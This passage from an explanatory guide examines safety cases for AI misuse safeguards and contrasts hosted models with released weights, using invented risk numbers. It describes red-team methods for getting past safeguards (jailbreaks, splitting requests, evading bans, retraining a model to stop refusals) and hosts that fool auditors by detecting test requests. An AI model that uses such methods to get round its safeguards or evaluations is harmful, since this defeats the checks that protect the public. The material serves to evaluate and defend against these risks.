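6. **If operators supply controls, what binds them?** Look for a contract, audit results and a recent drill. Then check whether the same weights are available to people who have signed nothing.
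7. **What standard of risk does the case use?** Ask for the absolute limit, the date of any baseline, and the total increase in risk since that date.
8. **Does the conclusion survive the pessimistic estimate?** If it holds only at the best guess, the developer should keep the weights private while it gathers more evidence.
9. **What did the case change during development?** A developer that began early should be able to point to data it removed, a design it rejected or a release it delayed.
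10. **Who will act on bad news after release?** The case should name the people who receive reports, the authorities and hosting companies they will warn, and the date until which the developer will pay for this work.

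## Work through one safety case, hosted and released

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model lacks this ability, so it argues that getting round the safeguards takes so long that few people succeed. Most of that argument depends on the provider hosting the model, so a model that passes when hosted can fail once its weights are released.

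### How the published case turns delay into risk

The case concerns people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if somebody spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering what such a person would need to ask. A red team, hired to get round the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers from the whole system, with its trained refusals and filters running. Testers can rephrase a request, split it into parts, start with the easiest ones or buy a jailbreak on the black market. Each answer gets a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer then plots each tester's fulfilled requests against time spent. Clymer and colleagues advise against using testers who own shares in the company, because those testers would gain from a launch.

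The developer measures the effect of account bans separately. If it banned the testers, they would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. So it lets them carry on, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds a time penalty to their results. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

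The next step converts the delay into risk. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with an unrestricted model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the safeguards in place. For example, someone who needs 200 answers and makes 10 requests a day would finish in 20 days with an unrestricted model. If the safeguards take up another 60 days, they reach the same chance of success on day 80, and many people will have given up by then.

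The developer estimates the yearly risk as

a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. It calculates this once for the safeguarded assistant and once for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds. (In the paper, the formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unrestricted model, apparently by mistake. Anyone who copies it will find that the assistant never adds any risk.)

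Red teaming continues after launch. As AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, more people will try to get round the safeguards and they will find new ways to do it, so the developer needs to keep estimating the risk. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response would have been fast enough.

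They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also suits only slow kinds of misuse. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or the harm follows within days, the developer may have no time to react.

### Which inputs need a host

| Input | While the provider hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, people's persistence, damage per success | Expert estimates, which logs can help check | Expert estimates only |
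| Chance of success without the model | Expert estimate | Unchanged |
| Chance of success with the unrestricted model | From capability tests | Still available, but the tests must include further training by an attacker |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | From the red team | Time needed to find or make an altered copy |
| Time lost to bans | From the second red team | None |
| Effect of daily repairs to the safeguards | Part of the evaluation | None on copies people already have |
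| Power to restrict access within a month | Yes | None |

On a hosted model, E(r) tends to grow with the number of requests, because the filters check each one and the provider keeps closing gaps. Someone with the weights only has to find or make an altered copy once. If that takes an afternoon, p_post is almost the same as p_pre, and the safeguards barely reduce the estimated risk.

The published case also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That can be true of a hosted model, but not once the developer publishes the weights.

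### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The calculation simplifies the one by Clymer and colleagues by replacing the time curves with one number, the share of people who get useful help. The other inputs resemble those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates risk from the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the harm they do.

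Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a serious misuse, and unrestricted help from the model raises each person's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. If all of them had that help, there would be 4 extra successes a year (1,000 × 0.004).

The developer sets a limit of 0.5 extra successes a year, or one every two years on average. That limit might be defensible for costly ransomware attacks but not for anything that could kill many people. For comparison, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

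| Release | Calculation | Extra successes a year | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with safeguards | 1,000 × 0.004 × 5% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Published weights | 1,000 × 0.004 × 80% | 3.2 | No |
| Published weights, filtered training data | 1,000 × 0.001 × 80% | 0.8 | No |
| Published weights, counting only the risk added to an existing open model's | 3.2 × 10% | 0.32 | Yes |

**Hosted.** With the safeguards, 5% of the 1,000 people still get useful help, which gives 0.2 extra successes. This result depends on the provider fixing jailbreaks quickly. If a new jailbreak gave everyone unrestricted help at once, the provider would have about four weeks to stop it before the expected total for that year passed 0.5. This assumption is harsher than the simulation in the published case, where people need time to benefit from a jailbreak.

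Once the weights are public, 80% of the 1,000 people can get an altered copy that doesn't refuse. The rest don't find one or can't run it. The expected number of extra successes is 3.2 a year, 16 times the hosted figure. If nothing else changes, that adds up to 16 over five years. If the model were only hosted, a provider that discovered its mistake after the first year could prevent most of those by withdrawing the model.

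**Published after filtering.** Suppose the developer leaves the most dangerous material out of the training data, which has worked well in tests on specific biology knowledge. The uplift falls from 0.4 to 0.1 percentage points, which already allows for an attacker who retrains the model. Publication leads to 0.8 extra successes a year. The model still fails, even though filtering has removed three quarters of the risk.

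The developer could keep the filtered model on its own servers, where the same safeguards would reduce the figure to 0.05. It could also delay publication until outside defences improve. If faster software updates halved the remaining uplift, publication would lead to 0.4 extra successes and would pass.

### How the same release can pass

Now suppose another open model already gives these people 90% of the uplift, or 0.36 of the 0.4 percentage points. Under the marginal standard, which counts only added risk, the unfiltered release is responsible for the remaining 10%, or 0.32 extra successes a year. That is within the limit, although the model is as dangerous as before.

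Ten releases that each add 0.32 successes a year would together add 3.2, as many as the single release that failed, yet each developer could correctly report that its own model had passed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that this can happen when developers compare each model with the riskiest ones already available. Compared with a world without modern AI, the release in the example would add the full 3.2 and fail. According to the same paper, developers' safety policies don't use a consistent baseline.

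The marginal standard also removes a reason to filter. If people can already get an uplift of 0.36 points from another model, a filtered model that gives 0.1 may add nothing. The unfiltered model passes too, so a developer that uses only this standard could publish without filtering.

The figure of 90% would be hard to establish in practice, because a model that scores 90% as high as another on a test doesn't necessarily give an attacker 90% as much help. Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on tests of unwritten biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other leading open models did about as well. Results like these suggest that a release would add little risk, but they don't directly measure how much a model would help an attacker.

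Releasing a model can add risk even if an equally capable one is already available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's. Bad actors must know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The same conditions matter for publishing weights. A well-known company's release could reach people who had never heard of the existing model, or be better at a step where that model is weak.

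Williams and colleagues also note that accidents increase with the number of people who use a risky model. For example, a second model that sometimes gives the same dangerous health advice as an existing one will harm more people if it reaches new users. The 0.32 figure covers only deliberate misuse, so the developer can't use it to show that other kinds of harm will be small.

### Which inputs decide the verdict

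A reviewer can change one input at a time and see when the verdict changes.

| Input | Hosted model passes up to | Unfiltered release passes up to | Filtered release passes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attempt misuse each year (1,000 in the example) | 2,500 | 156 | 625 |
| Uplift per person in percentage points (0.4, or 0.1 with filtering) | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Share who get useful help (5% hosted, 80% published) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

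The conclusion about the unfiltered release is the most secure. The developer could overturn it only by showing that one of the inputs was more than six times too high. Arguing that only half of the 1,000 people could get an altered copy would not be enough, because that would still mean 2 extra successes a year.

The hosted model has a smaller margin. Its safety case fails if more than 12.5% of people get useful help, and the expected share is 5%. The share could exceed 12.5% if real attackers are better than the testers or share a jailbreak widely, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on the red team's results and the speed of repairs.

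For the filtered release, the uplift is the most important number to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts for ranges instead of single figures, then running many simulations that draw from those ranges. Suppose the experts agree only that the uplift is between 0.03 and 0.3 percentage points. Publication would lead to between 0.24 and 2.4 extra successes a year, so the release could pass or fail. The developer should wait for better tests to narrow the range.

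The marginal verdict is also sensitive to small measurement errors. The release passes if the existing model supplies at least about 84% of the uplift but fails if it supplies 80%, and current tests can't measure the uplift that precisely.

The inputs can also affect one another. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts each year, but a free model that never refuses might lead more people to try. If publication raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500, the filtered release would lead to 1.2 extra successes instead of 0.8. Even that figure understates the effect of the release, because it leaves out any successes that the additional 500 people would achieve without the model's help.

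### The two sets of claims

The hosted claims below follow the structure of the published case, with the invented numbers filled in. The right-hand column lists the claims the developer would have to defend for an open release.

| Part of the case | Claim for the hosted model | Claim for the published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | While we host this model with its safeguards, it causes at most 0.5 extra successes a year. | These weights, and anything people make from them, cause at most 0.5 extra successes a year for as long as they remain useful to an attacker. |
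| Routes to harm | Helping novices in the way we studied is the only way the model could exceed the limit. | The same is true after skilled people have altered the model, added tools and shared the result. |
| Access to help | At most 5% of people who attempt misuse get useful help. | We assume that everyone who attempts misuse can remove the safeguards. |
| Ability | Unrestricted help raises a person's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. | Even after retraining, the model raises it by at most 0.05 percentage points. |
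| Change over time | We notice new jailbreaks and stop them within four weeks. | The uplift stays below that figure with better tools and cheaper computing. |
| Safeguards stay in place | Nobody outside the company can remove them, and the weights are secure. | The case doesn't depend on this. |
| If the case turns out to be wrong | We can withdraw the model. | We can warn people, but we can't recall any copies. |

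The ability claim for published weights uses 0.05 percentage points because the developer assumes that all 1,000 people get an altered copy. This assumption is stricter than the example's 80%, but it means the developer doesn't have to defend an estimate of how many people will fail to find one.

In the example, the claims for the hosted model hold if the provider can stop a jailbreak within four weeks. The claims for the published model fail on ability, because the uplift is 0.4 percentage points without filtering and still 0.1 with it. Better monitoring can't correct that. The developer would need more thorough filtering or stronger defences outside the model, and a new test to show that these worked.

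### Three faulty versions

A developer that wants to publish the example's weights could make the numbers come out right in several ways, perhaps without realising it.

After hosting the model for six months, the developer mistakenly reuses its old evaluation to estimate the risk of releasing the weights. It assumes that 5% of people who attempt misuse will get useful help, and concludes that release will cause 0.2 extra successes a year. But the 5% depended on filters, bans and repairs that only a host can enforce. With the correct share of 80%, the estimate is 3.2 extra successes a year.

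This mistake is visible when the safety case gives the same share of people who get useful help before and after release. A reviewer should also look for ban rates, repair times or hours needed to find a jailbreak in the part of the case that covers published weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a system whenever they change how they release it, which would catch the mistake.

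**The audited version may not be the published one.** An outside laboratory finds that a filtered version of the model raises a person's chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. Publishing that version would cause 0.4 extra successes a year, so it would pass. After the audit, the developer trains the model on more biology papers to make it more useful to doctors. The published version raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points and fails, because it would cause 0.8 extra successes a year.

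One sign here is an audit report that identifies the model by name instead of by cryptographic hash, or gives a hash that doesn't match the published file. Another is an audit that ended before the last training run, since it can't cover the final weights.

This can go wrong even if the developer changes nothing, because the auditors may have tested the model through a hosting company. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a customer is using, since hosts choose their own compression settings and safety software. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes worse possibilities, including a host that secretly substitutes another model or one that recognises test requests and sends only those to the real model. Auditors can avoid the problem by downloading the file the developer will publish and running it themselves.

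The developer tests only the original model with novices and finds that it raises their chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, because it refuses most dangerous requests. Even if all 1,000 people download it, that adds only 0.2 successes a year. The test may be accurate, but it measured the model's ability with the refusals in place. Once somebody removes them, the increase is 0.4 percentage points.

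A reviewer can spot this when a developer offers a high refusal rate as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or gives no results for an altered copy. Such results are rare. Casper and colleagues looked at ten widely downloaded open model families from 2025 and found them only for gpt-oss. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but a safety case can't rely on results that nobody has published or shown to the reviewer.
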